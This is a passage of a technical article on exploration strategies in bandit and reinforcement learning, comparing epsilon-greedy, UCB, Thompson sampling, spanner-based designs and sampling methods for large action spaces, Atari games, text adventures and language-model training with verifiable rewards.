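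Confidence intervals make the error this rare only if their assumptions hold. Suppose a shop compares two versions of a page over 10,000 visits. Version A leads to a sale worth 100 on 1 per cent of visits, so it earns 1.00 per visit on average. Version B earns 0.90 on every visit. If the designer uses an interval meant for rewards between 0 and 1, successive elimination drops version A if its first 91 trials bring no sale, which has a 0.99⁹¹, or 40 per cent, chance of happening. An interval that allowed for rewards of up to 100 would be a hundred times as wide, and elimination would drop neither version during the run.

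Epsilon-greedy with ε = 0.1 would show version A on at least 5 per cent of visits, or about 500 times. The chance of recording no sale in 500 trials is below 1 per cent. About five sales are too few to measure version A's average accurately, and the learner could easily favour version B for long periods. However, it would keep collecting the data it needs to correct itself.

Rewards that change over time also break the assumptions. If action 2 in the three-action example improved from a 40 to an 80 per cent success rate, a learner that had eliminated it would never try it again, and UCB1 would not try it for about 500 million steps. Epsilon-greedy with ε = 0.1 would try it on one step in thirty. Action 2's average would overtake action 1's after about 1,000 more trials, or 30,000 steps. This is slow mainly because the average still includes the thousand trials from before the improvement.

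Active epsilon-greedy can reinforce its own errors. When it excludes an action for some user, it records the maximum possible loss for that action in its data. This does no harm if the action is inferior. But if the method has wrongly excluded the best action, the recorded losses make the best policy look worse, and the method becomes less likely to try that action again.

Inverse gap weighting without elimination is safer in this respect, because it never gives an action zero probability. With rewards between 0 and 1, a hundred actions and γ = 10,000, it still tries even the worst-looking action about once in 10,000 steps. Epsilon-greedy with ε = 0.1 would try that action ten times as often.

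More trials cannot remove all of the prediction error if none of the candidate models fits the true rewards. *Adapting to Misspecification in Contextual Bandits* (2021) gives a bound for SquareCB in which, with K actions, a typical model error of e adds at most about e·√K to the loss on every step. With a hundred actions and an error of 0.01, that is about 0.1 per step, leaving out constants. Epsilon-greedy has the same problem when its greedy choice depends on a wrong model. Bietti and colleagues warn that upper-confidence methods make stronger assumptions about the model, and that these methods can have "uncontrolled" regret when those assumptions fail.

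## Exploring among thousands or millions of actions

When trying one action reveals nothing about the others, every method needs more trials as the number of actions grows. Suppose one of a million actions always gives a reward of 1 and the others give 0, and the learner has 100,000 steps. Its best strategy is to try a new action on every step until it finds the rewarding one. It succeeds in 10 per cent of runs, on average halfway through, so its expected total reward is about 5,000 out of a possible 100,000. Zhu, Foster and colleagues (2022) note in *Contextual Bandits with Large Action Spaces* that, without further assumptions, there are contextual bandit problems on which any algorithm's regret must grow in proportion to the number of actions.

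A learner can get around this limit in two ways. If the actions share features, a trial of one gives information about others. If many actions are good, the learner can settle for one of them instead of looking for the best. Zhu's dissertation, *Interactive Machine Learning* (2023), develops methods of both kinds. Where actions have no useful structure, Zhu measures the learner against an easier standard than the single best action, such as the average of the top 1 per cent.

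### Shared features and G-optimal design

Suppose d known numbers, called features, describe each action. For a news article, these might be an embedding, a list of numbers that a language model computes from the text so that similar articles get similar lists. Zhu and colleagues assume that an action's expected reward is a weighted sum of its features. The learner doesn't know the weights, which may depend on the user in a complicated way, but it can use a neural network to predict them. For any one user, it needs d weights instead of a separate average for each of the K actions.

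How accurately it learns the weights depends on which actions it tries. Take the simplest case, in which the weights are the same for everyone and the learner estimates them by least squares. Let z be the column of an action's features, and let V be the average of z·zᵀ over the exploratory draws, which is a d-by-d matrix. After n draws, the variance of the predicted reward for an action with features z is the variance of the noise multiplied by

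zᵀV⁻¹z / n

The factor zᵀV⁻¹z is large when few of the draws resembled that action. A G-optimal design is the distribution over actions that minimizes the largest of these factors. Kiefer and Wolfowitz proved in 1960 that a design can always reduce the largest factor to d, the number of features, however many actions there are. With 50 features, 5,000 draws from the design are therefore enough to predict every action at least as accurately as 100 trials of that action alone would.

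Epsilon-greedy's uniform draw is a special case of such a design. If actions have nothing in common, each needs its own feature, so d equals K, and an action's factor is 1 divided by its probability of being drawn. A uniform draw makes every factor K, which is the best possible. Uniform exploration is therefore the most accurate way to learn about all the actions when they are unrelated, but it can be very inaccurate when they are related.

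### SpannerGreedy and the catalogue full of copies

SpannerGreedy, the simpler of two methods from Zhu and colleagues, works like epsilon-greedy, except that it draws its exploratory trials from a design over the features.

Computing the exact design is too slow in general, so the method uses a barycentric spanner, a set of d actions chosen so that any other action's features are a weighted sum of theirs, with weights between −C and C (for example, C = 2). When exploring, the learner picks uniformly at random from these d actions. With d = 50 features and a million actions, all exploratory trials go to 50 actions. If the features do not depend on the user, the designer needs to find the spanner only once.

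The benefit is easiest to see in a catalogue with one item of type A, with features (1, 0), and 999,999 identical items of type B, with features (0, 1). A uniform draw reaches A once in a million draws on average, or once in ten million steps when ε = 0.1. A design over the two features gives A half the draws, or one step in twenty. The average number of exploratory draws needed to reach A falls from a million to 2, while the number for B rises only from about 1 to 2.

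A linear model does not fix this by itself. A learner that treated all the copies of B as identical would pool their data, but uniform exploration would still give it almost no data about A.

The harm from uniform draws depends on the share of the rarest type of item, not on the size of the catalogue. If 1 per cent of the million items were of type A, the factor for A would be 100 instead of a million. If half were, uniform draws would match the design exactly. Likewise, in d dimensions, when the items' feature vectors have equal length and point evenly in all directions, V is proportional to the identity matrix and every factor is d, so a uniform draw is already G-optimal. A diverse catalogue therefore needs no special design, provided the learner's model uses the features.

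A design also has a drawback, because it ignores reward. Suppose A succeeds 10 per cent of the time and B 60 per cent. With ε = 0.1, SpannerGreedy keeps taking A on 5 per cent of steps and loses an average of 0.025 reward per step for as long as it runs. Uniform exploration would lose almost nothing, since nearly every random draw lands on a copy of B. The design protects the learner against overlooking a rare good item, but it also makes the learner keep trying a rare item after finding it to be poor.

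### SpannerIGW and the √T rate

The second method, SpannerIGW, reduces this cost by adding inverse gap weighting, which gives an action less probability the further its predicted reward falls below the greedy action's. At each step the learner does the following:

1. It divides each action's features by √(1 + η·g), where g is the action's estimated gap and η is a number the designer sets.
2. It computes a spanner for the shrunken features. An action with a large gap now has a short feature vector, so it tends to enter the spanner only if no better action covers the same direction.
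3. It gives half the weight to the greedy action and spreads the other half over the spanner.
4. It divides each weight by λ + η·g, where λ is a number between 1/2 and 1 that makes the probabilities add up to 1.

In the catalogue of copies, with η = 1,000, item A has a weight of 1/4 and a gap of 0.5. The learner takes it about once in 2,000 steps and loses 0.00025 per step on average, a hundredth of what SpannerGreedy loses.

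The table compares the regret bounds for a million actions, 50 features and a million steps. It leaves out constants, logarithms and the error of the model that predicts the weights, so only large differences between the bounds are meaningful.

| Method | Growth of regret | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Epsilon-greedy | K^(1/3)·T^(2/3) | 1,000,000 |
| Inverse gap weighting | √(KT) | 1,000,000 |
| SpannerGreedy | d^(2/3)·T^(2/3) | 136,000 |
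| SpannerIGW | d·√T | 50,000 |

The first two bounds equal the number of steps, so they guarantee nothing. The last two rely on a spanner, which only approximates the best design. An exact design would improve them to d^(1/3)·T^(2/3) and √(dT).

### Experiments with up to 2.8 million actions

Zhu and colleagues tested the methods on a task in which the learner reads the text around a mention of a concept and must choose the concept's name from 14,031 candidates. A correct choice earns a reward, and the run lasts 2.8 million steps. The table gives 90 per cent confidence intervals for the average reward per thousand steps, with a simple model and with a neural network. In supervised learning, the models receive the correct answer every time, so the results show what they could achieve without having to explore.

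| Method | Simple model | Neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Epsilon-greedy | 5.0–6.3 | 7.2–8.5 |
| SpannerGreedy | 6.3–7.1 | 6.7–8.3 |
| SquareCB (inverse gap weighting) | 7.6–8.6 | 10.4–11.3 |
| SpannerIGW | 8.8–9.7 | 11.2–12.2 |
| Supervised learning | 31.2–31.3 | 36.7–36.8 |

With the neural network, replacing uniform draws with a design did not help epsilon-greedy, and switching to inverse gap weighting helped much more. One possible reason is that the names are diverse enough for uniform draws to cover the 50 features well, so epsilon-greedy's main fault is that it ignores estimated reward when it explores. All four methods remained far below supervised learning, so 2.8 million steps were not enough to make up for the missing feedback about actions not taken.

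The design mattered more when the researchers added copies of one name. In a version with 311 names, SpannerIGW was correct on 12.6 to 13.0 per cent of steps, and SquareCB on 12.2 to 12.6 per cent. After they added 1,024 copies, SpannerIGW's result did not change, but SquareCB's fell to between 8.3 and 8.6 per cent. They report the same pattern for SpannerGreedy and epsilon-greedy but give no figures.

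In the largest test, SpannerGreedy chose product tags from 2.8 million possibilities over 1.7 million steps. When it chose one tag per step, it could not try every action even once, and its average reward was 0.10. The average rose to 0.44 when it chose five tags at a time, three of them for exploration, compared with about 0.19 for an earlier method that organises the actions in a tree. Zhu and colleagues credit the embeddings for the improvement. The test did not include an epsilon-greedy learner with the same embeddings, so we cannot tell from it how much the choice of exploratory actions contributed. SpannerGreedy was also slower, taking 160 milliseconds per decision against about 8.

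### Sampling near a promising item

A spanner picks out actions that differ from one another as much as possible, which suits learning but may annoy a listener who has just chosen a jazz record. The method that Bendada and colleagues built for Deezer, von Mises–Fisher exploration, stays close to what the listener asked for. Every song has an embedding of length 1, so the songs are points on a sphere. Starting from the embedding v of the chosen song, the method takes two steps:

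1. It draws a random point u on the sphere from the von Mises–Fisher distribution, whose density is proportional to exp(κ·vᵀu). A larger κ keeps u closer to v, and κ = 0 makes every point equally likely.
2. It finds the song nearest to u with a fast approximate search and recommends that song.

The random draw takes the same time for any number of songs, and the search does not have to examine every song. On a public set of a million word embeddings, an exhaustive search handled 34 queries per second, while four approximate methods handled between 6,197 and 23,436.

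When the catalogue is large and its embeddings are spread uniformly over the sphere, the method chooses each song with nearly the same probability as Boltzmann exploration. In an uneven catalogue the two differ, because the method's chance of picking a song also depends on how much of the sphere lies nearer to that song than to any other. Copies of one song share a single region of the sphere, so adding copies does not raise their combined chance. In the catalogue with one A and 999,999 copies of B, a draw with κ = 0 would pick A half the time, as the design does.

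Deezer tested von Mises–Fisher exploration in early 2024 on a feature that builds a 40-song playlist from one song. The test involved millions of users, and the baseline picked songs at random from the 500 nearest to the starting song. Users given the von Mises–Fisher playlists added 11 per cent more recommended songs to their favourites than users given the baseline's. Truncated Boltzmann exploration, which applies the Boltzmann formula to the same 500 neighbours, did about equally well, but its playlists for a given starting song were more alike, with a similarity score 35 per cent higher.

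Bendada and colleagues reject epsilon-greedy for this purpose because most songs in the catalogue would be poor recommendations, but no group in their test received songs drawn uniformly from the whole catalogue. The test measured how well users liked the playlists, not how much the system learned from them. Like epsilon-greedy, their method ignores how often a song has been tried. It avoids unsuitable songs only to the extent that the embeddings accurately reflect which songs are similar.

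### Sharing information through categories and shortlists

Thompson sampling can also share information between actions if its prior links them. Aouali (2026), in *On-Policy and Off-Policy Learning for Large Action Spaces*, assumes that a few hidden effects, such as the appeal of a category, influence the rewards of many items. The learner draws values for the shared effects from their posterior, draws each item's parameters given those values, and takes the item with the highest reward under these draws. If several items in a category give low rewards, the learner also lowers its estimates for the untried ones and becomes less likely to try them.

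The regret, averaged over problems drawn from the prior, is of order √(T·d·K_eff) up to logarithms, where K_eff is an effective number of actions. K_eff is far below K when a few effects explain most of the differences between items. The structure also saves memory: with 10,000 items, 10 features and 100 effects, the full posterior would need about ten billion numbers and the structured one about two million. In Aouali's experiments, the advantage over standard methods grew with the number of actions. This advantage depends on an informative prior, and an item that differs from the rest of its category may take longer to be tried.

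In *Human-inspired, Task-Dimension-Guided Exploration for Efficient Learning in High Dimensions*, Zhu, An and Ji (2026) let the learner explore the categories directly. Their method, TDGE, groups the tags that describe items into broad dimensions, such as genre or mood. It first chooses promising dimensions, then tags within them, and finally an item that has those tags. The reward updates the estimates at all three levels.

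Over 10,000 steps on film, music and shopping data, TDGE lowered the regret of two neural methods by 4.5 to 31 per cent. With a linear model, it lowered regret by 32 per cent on the film data but made no significant difference on the other two datasets. TDGE and the methods it was compared with always made the final choice from at most ten items the user had already rated. The experiments are therefore evidence that exploring tags produces better shortlists, but they did not test exploration of a full catalogue.

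A shortlist can also come from earlier tasks. *Representative Action Selection for Large Action Space* (Zhou and Mannor, 2025) uses the example of a pharmacy that cannot stock every drug. The method samples past patients, finds a near-best drug for each, and stocks only those drugs. With 300 sampled patients, a group of similar drugs that is best for 1 per cent of patients has a 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent, chance of being left out. The regret for a new patient then depends on the number of drugs in stock, with an added loss on every step if the ideal drug is missing. The method needs good solutions to the earlier tasks, so it moves much of the exploration to those tasks.

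### Settling for a good action

Without features or earlier tasks, a learner can still do well if good actions are common. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Algorithms in Multi-Armed Bandit with Many Arms*, Bayati, Hamidi and colleagues (2020) study problems in which K is larger than √T. Like Overman and Bayati, they assume that near-perfect actions are fairly common, for example because success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

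With this many actions, even trying each one once is too wasteful. With 100,000 actions and a million steps, it loses about 50,000 successes, because the average action succeeds only half the time. The learner can instead pick m actions at random and ignore the rest. Trying each of these once loses about m/2 successes. The best of them falls short of a perfect action by about 1/m on average, which loses about T/m successes over a run of T steps. With m = √T = 1,000, the two losses are 500 and 1,000. Finding the best of the thousand takes further trials, but these increase the loss only by logarithmic factors. Bayati and colleagues prove that the regret of UCB on such a random subset is of order √T, up to logarithms, and that no method can do better in this setting.

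Methods that direct their exploration waste many trials if they keep all 100,000 actions. UCB1 tries every action once before it repeats any, so over fewer than 100,000 steps it would do no better than choosing at random. If one action has succeeded ten times out of ten and the other 99,999 are untried with uniform priors, Thompson sampling would take the successful action only about once in 9,000 steps, because the highest of so many random draws is almost always extremely close to 1. Any untried action could be the best, but the learner does not have enough steps left to benefit from finding it.

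Bayati and colleagues simulated normally distributed rewards with a standard deviation of 1 and averages spread evenly between 0 and 1. A greedy learner that tried each action once and then always took the one with the highest average reward so far had lower regret than UCB, even when UCB was restricted to a random subset of the actions. Greedy choice on a random subset had the lowest regret of all the methods, including Thompson sampling, and also did best in a contextual version with 300 actions and 8,000 steps.

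### Why greedy choice works with many good actions

With success-or-failure rewards, the greedy learner discards poor actions quickly. After one trial of each, about half the actions have an average reward of 1. The learner stays with one of these until it fails, then moves to another whose average is still 1. An action that succeeds 30 per cent of the time lasts 1.4 further trials on average, and one that succeeds 99 per cent of the time lasts 100. Bayati and colleagues call this free exploration, because the learner tests many actions without choosing one that looks worse than the current best.

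Bad luck will make the learner drop some good actions too, but it is unlikely to drop all of them. Bayati and colleagues show that the average of an action with a success rate of 0.9 or more has at least a 20 per cent chance of never falling to 0.8. As long as one action's average stays above 0.8, the learner cannot settle on one with an average below 0.8. With 300 actions spread evenly between 0 and 1, about 30 have success rates above 0.9. The chance that all 30 averages fall to 0.8 at some point is at most about 1 in 900.

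Epsilon-greedy has little to gain from its random draws here, because the error they guard against is already unlikely when there are many good actions. With ε = 0.1 and success rates spread evenly, the random draws would lose about 0.05 successes per step, or 50,000 over a million steps.

The theory supports the greedy learner less strongly than the simulations do. On a suitable random subset of actions, its proven regret bound is of order √T for success-or-failure rewards but T^(2/3) for the normally distributed rewards used in the main simulations. Based on these bounds alone, UCB on a subset would be the better choice.

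### When settling fails

The argument fails when good actions are scarce. *Be Greedy in Multi-Armed Bandits* (Jedor, Louëdec and Perchet, 2021) gives an example with two actions that succeed 90 and 10 per cent of the time. The first two trials have a 1 per cent chance of leaving the greedy learner stuck on the worse action, which adds 8,000 to the expected regret over a million steps. In the contextual experiment by Bayati and colleagues, greedy choice did much worse with 8 actions than with 300.

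Jedor and colleagues prove a bound that makes the condition explicit. If N actions are within x of the best, the greedy learner's regret is at most

T·exp(−N·x²/2) + 3xT + 6K/x

plus the cost of trying each action once. The first term covers the risk of dropping all N good actions, the second the loss from settling for one of them, and the third the trials spent on actions that are worse. For x = 0.1, the first term falls to 1 per cent of T only when N reaches about 920. The bound allows for noisier rewards than successes and failures, and it is probably too pessimistic in practice.

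Which method does better also depends on the length of the run. Jedor and colleagues find that greedy choice does better than UCB with many actions and a short run, while UCB overtakes it in a long enough run, which can mean an extremely long one. *The Greedy Advantage in Finite-Horizon Bandits* (2026) describes versions of the greedy rule that can be adjusted to abandon competing actions earlier or later. Abandoning them earlier saves trials but increases the risk of settling permanently on an inferior action, a mistake that loses more reward the longer the run.

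Choosing the size of the random subset requires some idea of how common good actions are. Ji, Di and colleagues (2026), in *Bandits with Multiple Optimal Arms*, study problems in which exactly A of the K actions are best. With a subset of the right size, the regret is about

(K − A)/√(KA) · √T

ignoring logarithms. With 10,000 actions, a hundred of them best, and a million steps, this is about 9,900, compared with 100,000 for the usual √(KT).

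The recommended subset in this example has about 1,440 actions, so it almost certainly contains at least one of the hundred best actions. If only ten actions were best, the same subset would miss them all in 21 per cent of runs. Ji and colleagues prove that any learner that does nearly as well as possible when there are many best actions must have much higher regret than necessary on some problems where there are few.

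A learner with some prior information about each action can avoid trying every action once. Overman and Bayati simulated greedy and Boltzmann learners that start with a separate prior for each action and rank the actions by posterior mean. These learners may never try an action with a poor prior. With many actions, they did better than UCB and Thompson sampling, even when the priors were noisy.

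## Random exploration over sequences of decisions

In the bandit problems so far, an action gave its reward immediately and had no effect on the next choice. In reinforcement learning problems such as mazes and video games, an action changes the situation the learner faces next, and the reward may come only many steps later. The learner plays many episodes of up to H steps each. For every situation, it estimates the value of each action, meaning the total reward it can expect over the rest of the episode if it takes that action and then plays well. Epsilon-greedy still applies, and the greedy action is now the one with the highest estimated value in that situation.

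An episode of H steps with A actions available at each step has A^H possible action sequences. Four actions give about a million sequences over ten steps and about a trillion over twenty. Uniform exploration can therefore be extremely wasteful even when the learner has only a few actions at each step.

### A reward ten steps away

Suppose a learner has four actions at each step, only one of them correct, and gets a large reward only if it picks the correct action ten times in a row. If it picks uniformly at random, it succeeds with probability 1/4¹⁰, or about once in a million attempts.

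Epsilon-greedy can do much worse. With ε = 0.1 and a wrong greedy action at every step, it makes each correct move with probability 0.1/4 = 0.025, and all ten with probability 0.025¹⁰, or about 10⁻¹⁶. At a thousand attempts per second, the first success would take about 300,000 years on average. The greedy action could be wrong at every step if, for example, one of the incorrect moves earned a small immediate reward. If the learner has received no reward, its estimates are tied and it moves at random, so its chance is again one in a million.

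Epsilon-greedy exploration works much better when the greedy choices are mostly right, because the learner takes the greedy action with probability 0.925 at each step where that action is correct.

| Steps with a wrong greedy action | Chance of ten correct moves |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 81 |
| 2 | 1 in 3,000 |
| 3 | 1 in 110,000 |
| 10 | 1 in 10¹⁶ |

Each additional correction makes success 37 times less likely, so epsilon-greedy searches well among sequences that differ from its current behaviour in one or two places but hardly searches the rest. The number of actions also matters more than in a bandit problem. Doubling it from four to eight roughly halves the chance of making a single correction, but divides the chance of making ten corrections by about a thousand.

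### Committing to one guess for a whole episode

*Generalization and Exploration via Randomized Value Functions* (Osband, Van Roy and Wen, 2014) gives a formal example with only two actions. The learner starts at the left end of a chain of N states and has N − 1 steps to reach the right end, the only state with a reward. A move to the left always works. A move to the right fails with probability 1/N and takes the learner left, so even a perfect player reaches the end in only about 37 per cent of episodes.

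Until the learner first reaches the end, all its estimates are zero, so both epsilon-greedy and Boltzmann exploration choose left or right with equal probability. The chance of choosing right every time is 1/2^(N−1). With 50 states, and allowing for failed moves, the first reward takes about 1.5 × 10¹⁵ episodes on average. Changing ε or the temperature makes no difference while the estimates are tied.

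The alternative that Osband and colleagues propose, randomised value functions, extends the idea of Thompson sampling to whole episodes:

1. Before each episode, the learner works backwards from the last step. For each step, it uses past data to compute a posterior for the values of the actions and draws one plausible set of values from it.
2. It uses the values drawn for one step when estimating the values for the step before.
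3. During the episode, it always takes the action with the highest drawn value.

The values of rarely tried actions vary most from draw to draw. When the draw happens to give a high value to an unexplored state near the end of the chain, step 2 passes that value back to the earlier states. The learner then has a reason to go right at every step, and it follows this plan for the whole episode. But under epsilon-greedy, one random move to the right gives the learner no reason to make another.

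In simulations with 50 states, this method consistently learned the best policy within about 500 episodes. The task was made easier by describing the states with ten features that could represent the true values exactly. Epsilon-greedy had the same features but could not use them before finding a reward. In a further test with 20 states, Osband and colleagues added noise to the features. The method still worked with moderate noise but failed when the noise was large. They also proved that, without any features, its regret after T steps is at most of order √(H³SAT), where S is the number of states. The loss therefore no longer grows exponentially with the length of the chain.

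### Where epsilon-greedy is efficient

Epsilon-greedy was nevertheless the usual choice in the work on Atari video games that made deep reinforcement learning famous in the 2010s. *Guarantees for Epsilon-Greedy Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation* (Dann, Mansour and colleagues, 2022) explains this by showing that the learner only has to find a policy better than its current one, and then repeat the process from there, rather than find the best policy all at once.

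They measure how easy this is with the myopic exploration gap, α. For any policy better than the current greedy one, let v be the extra reward it earns per episode. Let c be the largest ratio, over all situations and actions, between how often either policy takes that action in that situation and how often the exploring learner does. Then α is the highest value of v/√c over all the better policies. This value is therefore small for a better policy that depends on situations that random deviations almost never reach.

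Dann and colleagues prove that the learner uses poor policies for at most about H²d/α² episodes, ignoring logarithmic factors, where d measures the complexity of the problem. They also construct problems on which epsilon-greedy takes on the order of S/α² episodes, so the dependence on α is unavoidable.

If actions don't affect later situations, the problem is a contextual bandit, and α is at least √(ε/A) times the reward the current policy loses. The factor 1/α² is then proportional to A/ε, as in the earlier bandit calculations. In the worst case, the factor is proportional to (A/ε)^H.

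Dann and colleagues illustrate the range between these extremes with a 13-step walk across a grid. The figures below are for four actions and ε = 0.1.

- If the only reward is at the goal, 1/α² is about 3 × 10²¹.
- If there are also small rewards every two steps along the shortest path, 1/α² is at most about 1.1 million. A learner that misses one of these rewards can reach it by changing at most two moves.
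- If the small rewards lead to the wrong corner, the learner first learns to follow them. From then on, reaching the goal is as hard as if they did not exist.

The same analysis gives a regret bound that grows as T^((h+1)/(h+2)), where T is the number of episodes and h is roughly the number of moves the learner has to change at once to find an improvement. For h = 1, this is the T^(2/3) rate of the bandit case. For h = 10, it is T^(11/12), which is close to linear.

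Many Atari games give points often enough for small improvements to show in the score. Researchers classed a few that do not, such as *Montezuma's Revenge* and *Pitfall!*, as hard exploration games. *Temporally-Extended ε-Greedy Exploration* (Dabney, Ostrovski and Barreto, 2020) cites a comparison in which several sophisticated methods designed for these hard games did significantly worse than epsilon-greedy on the other games. The paper adds that epsilon-greedy makes few assumptions about the problem, and that its random moves do not depend on how learning is going. Bad estimates therefore do not make its random moves worse, although they still harm its greedy moves.

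### Repeating the random action

Dabney and colleagues make a small change to epsilon-greedy. When the learner explores, it picks an action uniformly at random and repeats it for n steps, where n is drawn with probability proportional to 1/n². Most repeats are short, but about 6 per cent last ten steps or more.

Repetition helps if the same action is right several times in a row. In the ten-step example, suppose that all ten correct moves are "go right". The learner succeeds if it starts exploring on the first step, picks "right" and keeps going for at least ten steps. This happens with probability 0.1 × 1/4 × 0.064, or about once in 630 attempts, compared with once in 10¹⁶ for ordinary epsilon-greedy. If the correct move changes at every step, repetition makes success almost ninety times less likely.

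The researchers tested the method on 57 Atari games with R2D2, a strong learning system of the time. The table gives the results after 30 billion frames of play. The human gap is how far the system falls short of human players on average, so lower is better.

| Exploration in R2D2 | Median score (human = 1) | Human gap |
|---|---|---|
| Standard epsilon-greedy | 16.44 | 0.102 |
| Bonus for unfamiliar screens | 11.14 | 0.151 |
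| Bootstrapped DQN | 16.62 | 0.096 |
| Epsilon-greedy with repeats | 17.77 | 0.077 |

The bonus often did best on the hard exploration games but lowered scores on others. Bootstrapped DQN, which adapts randomised value functions to neural networks, did only slightly better than epsilon-greedy across a broad set of games, probably because few of them resemble the chain, where randomised value functions have a huge advantage.

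Exploring by repeating actions relies on each action having much the same effect everywhere. Dabney and colleagues expect the method to do worse than ordinary epsilon-greedy in mazes that require frequent turns or on grids full of mines. A learner may also spend thousands of steps walking into a wall.

### Ruling out commands in a text game

Another fix is to reduce the number of actions. In the text adventure *Zork*, the player types commands such as "open mailbox", and most combinations of a verb and an object make no sense in a given place. In *Learn What Not to Learn*, Zahavy, Haroush and colleagues (2018) gave a learner 1,227 commands: every pairing of 19 verbs with 62 objects, plus 49 special phrases.

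The game rejects impossible commands with replies such as "you cannot take that". The researchers trained one network to predict these rejections from the description of the scene, and another to estimate the value of each command. In each scene, the learner dropped a command if the lower end of the confidence interval for its chance of rejection was above a threshold. It then applied epsilon-greedy to the remaining commands.

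The learner still picks uniformly at random, but from a much shorter list. The benefit multiplies over a sequence. The chance of picking three particular commands in a row is one in 1.8 billion with 1,227 commands, but one in 8,000 if only 20 are left. The learner can also rule out a command much sooner than it could by learning its value, because the rejection comes immediately, while the consequences of a valid command may take many steps to appear.

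In a part of the game with 215 commands, the method did about as well as a learner restricted by hand to 35 relevant ones, and much better than the same system without elimination. In the full game, it scored 39 out of a possible 350 after a million steps with 131 useful commands. An earlier program with about 150 commands had scored 13.5. With all 1,227 commands, the method scored 16, while an earlier program with about 500 had scored 8.8.

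These comparisons overstate what elimination contributed, because the programs also differed in other ways. *Comprehensible Context-driven Text Game Playing* (2019) reports a score of 40 in a million steps without elimination. *Algorithmic Improvements for Deep Reinforcement Learning applied to Interactive Fiction* (2019) describes a system that matched the score of Zahavy and colleagues' method in about half the steps. All the learners in that study got stuck at 35 points, at a troll fight that depends on timing. Removing nonsensical commands makes each step easier, but the learner still has to find the right sequence of sensible ones.

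### Exploring over tokens

Reinforcement learning of language models has a far larger action set. A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token is an action. According to *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), Llama 3 has a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a common form of training, the model writes a full solution to a problem and a program checks the final answer. The whole solution, which can be thousands of tokens long, receives a single reward of 1 if the answer is correct and 0 otherwise.

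Uniform exploration is impractical here. If 20 tokens would make sense at some point in a solution, a uniform draw picks one of them once in 6,400 tries. Even with ε = 0.01, a thousand-token solution would contain about ten random tokens, and only one solution in 23,000 would contain none. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, remark that uniform sampling would eventually produce a correct solution, but would take an infeasible amount of computing.

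The model instead draws each token from its own probability distribution. This has the form of Boltzmann exploration, with the model's scores in place of average rewards. Sampling this way works because the model has learned from large amounts of text which tokens are plausible, and gives nearly all the others a probability close to zero. The designer can still adjust the temperature, but *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) notes that a high temperature produces nonsense and a low one produces repetitive answers. *Let it Calm* (2025) therefore uses a high temperature at the start of an answer, where many continuations are reasonable, and lowers it later.

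In *Rethinking Entropy Regularization in Large Reasoning Models*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2025) rewarded a mathematics model for high entropy, a measure of how evenly it spreads probability over the tokens. When the bonus was slightly too large, the model was choosing almost uniformly from its whole vocabulary within 40 training steps, and its text became meaningless. This happened because the vocabulary is so large. Spreading probability evenly over ten sensible tokens gives an entropy of ln 10 = 2.3, while spreading it over 128,000 tokens gives 11.8, so most of the available bonus comes from useless tokens.

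Jiang and colleagues then restricted the bonus to the most probable tokens, and to the points in a solution where the model was most uncertain. They also aimed for the model's initial entropy instead of the highest possible. Averaged over five sets of mathematics problems, accuracy was 46.1 per cent with these changes, 44.2 without a bonus and 44.5 with an ordinary one. When the model instead gave its most common answer out of 8 or 32 attempts, the figures were 54.6, 48.7 and 49.2 per cent, in the same order.

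The same idea works for whole actions. In an experiment with Battleship and Minesweeper, *Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees* (2025) uses a form of epsilon-greedy in which the language model proposes the exploratory move. The exploration rate starts at 0.5 and falls to zero over 20 steps.

### What sampling from the model can miss

Sampling from the model avoids most of the waste, but training can only reinforce solutions that the model produces. If the model solves a problem once in a thousand attempts on average, eight attempts have a 0.8 per cent chance of producing any reward.

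Yue and colleagues measured this limit by giving models k attempts at each problem and counting the problem as solved if any attempt was correct. Models trained with reinforcement learning did better than the original models when k was small, but the original models overtook them when k was large. With a model of 32 billion parameters and 128 attempts, the original solved about 9 per cent more of the problems in one mathematics test. The researchers checked 25 hard problems that an original model had solved and found that it had produced at least one valid solution for 24 of them, so lucky guesses do not explain the result.

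During one training run, the success rate on a single attempt rose from 26.1 to 42.5 per cent, while the share of problems solved within 256 attempts fell. The models' answers had become less varied, but raising the sampling temperature afterwards recovered only a little of the loss. These were open models from early 2025 with relatively short training, so the result does not set a limit on what later systems can do.

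Training can also teach a model to combine skills in new ways. *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026) tests this on problems that require applying several simple functions in succession. After reinforcement learning on three-function problems, accuracy on four-function problems rose from 4.8 to 42.6 per cent. The model had never been trained on the longer problems, although it could already solve a few of them.

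Theory supports part of the finding by Yue and colleagues. In *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025) prove that an algorithm that can find answers only by sampling from a model must generate roughly as many as the original model would need to produce a good one by chance. This number is capped, and the cap depends on how strongly training penalises departures from the original model. Deliberate exploration can greatly reduce the number of answers that need checking, but not the number that must be generated. Having fewer answers to check still helps when each check requires a person or a slow program.

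The minimum can be lower if the algorithm explores one step at a time. Suppose a solution needs ten correct choices and the model gets each one right with probability 1/2. It then produces a full solution once in 1,024 attempts on average. Foster and colleagues show that, under additional assumptions, an algorithm can exploit the much higher chance of getting a single choice right by returning to partial solutions and continuing from there.

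Rewarding only the final answer can also be enough if each correct step makes success more likely. In *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?*, Barzilai, Wolf and Basri (2026) show that training makes a step more common if the model is more likely to reach a correct answer with it than without it. If every correct step clearly raises the chance of a correct answer, the number of training rounds grows only with the square of the solution's length. Otherwise, learning can take exponentially long, much as epsilon-greedy does on a grid with no intermediate rewards. If the starting model is poor, a correct early step may give no clear advantage, because the model makes so many later mistakes that it seldom reaches a correct answer.

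Some recent methods try to produce solutions that the model would rarely write by itself. *Boosting LLM Exploration via Weak-Model Guidance in RLVR* (2026) has smaller models write part of the solution, because their approaches differ from the larger model's, and reports better results than standard training in most of its tests. *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models* (2025) encourages answers that differ from one another in the model's internal representation. *Parameter Exploration for RLVR via Variational Learning* (2026) adds noise to the model's parameters instead of its individual choices. In earlier work on simulated robots, parameter noise held fixed for a whole episode consistently did at least as well as separate noise on each action.

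## When uniform exploration hurts and when it pays in practice

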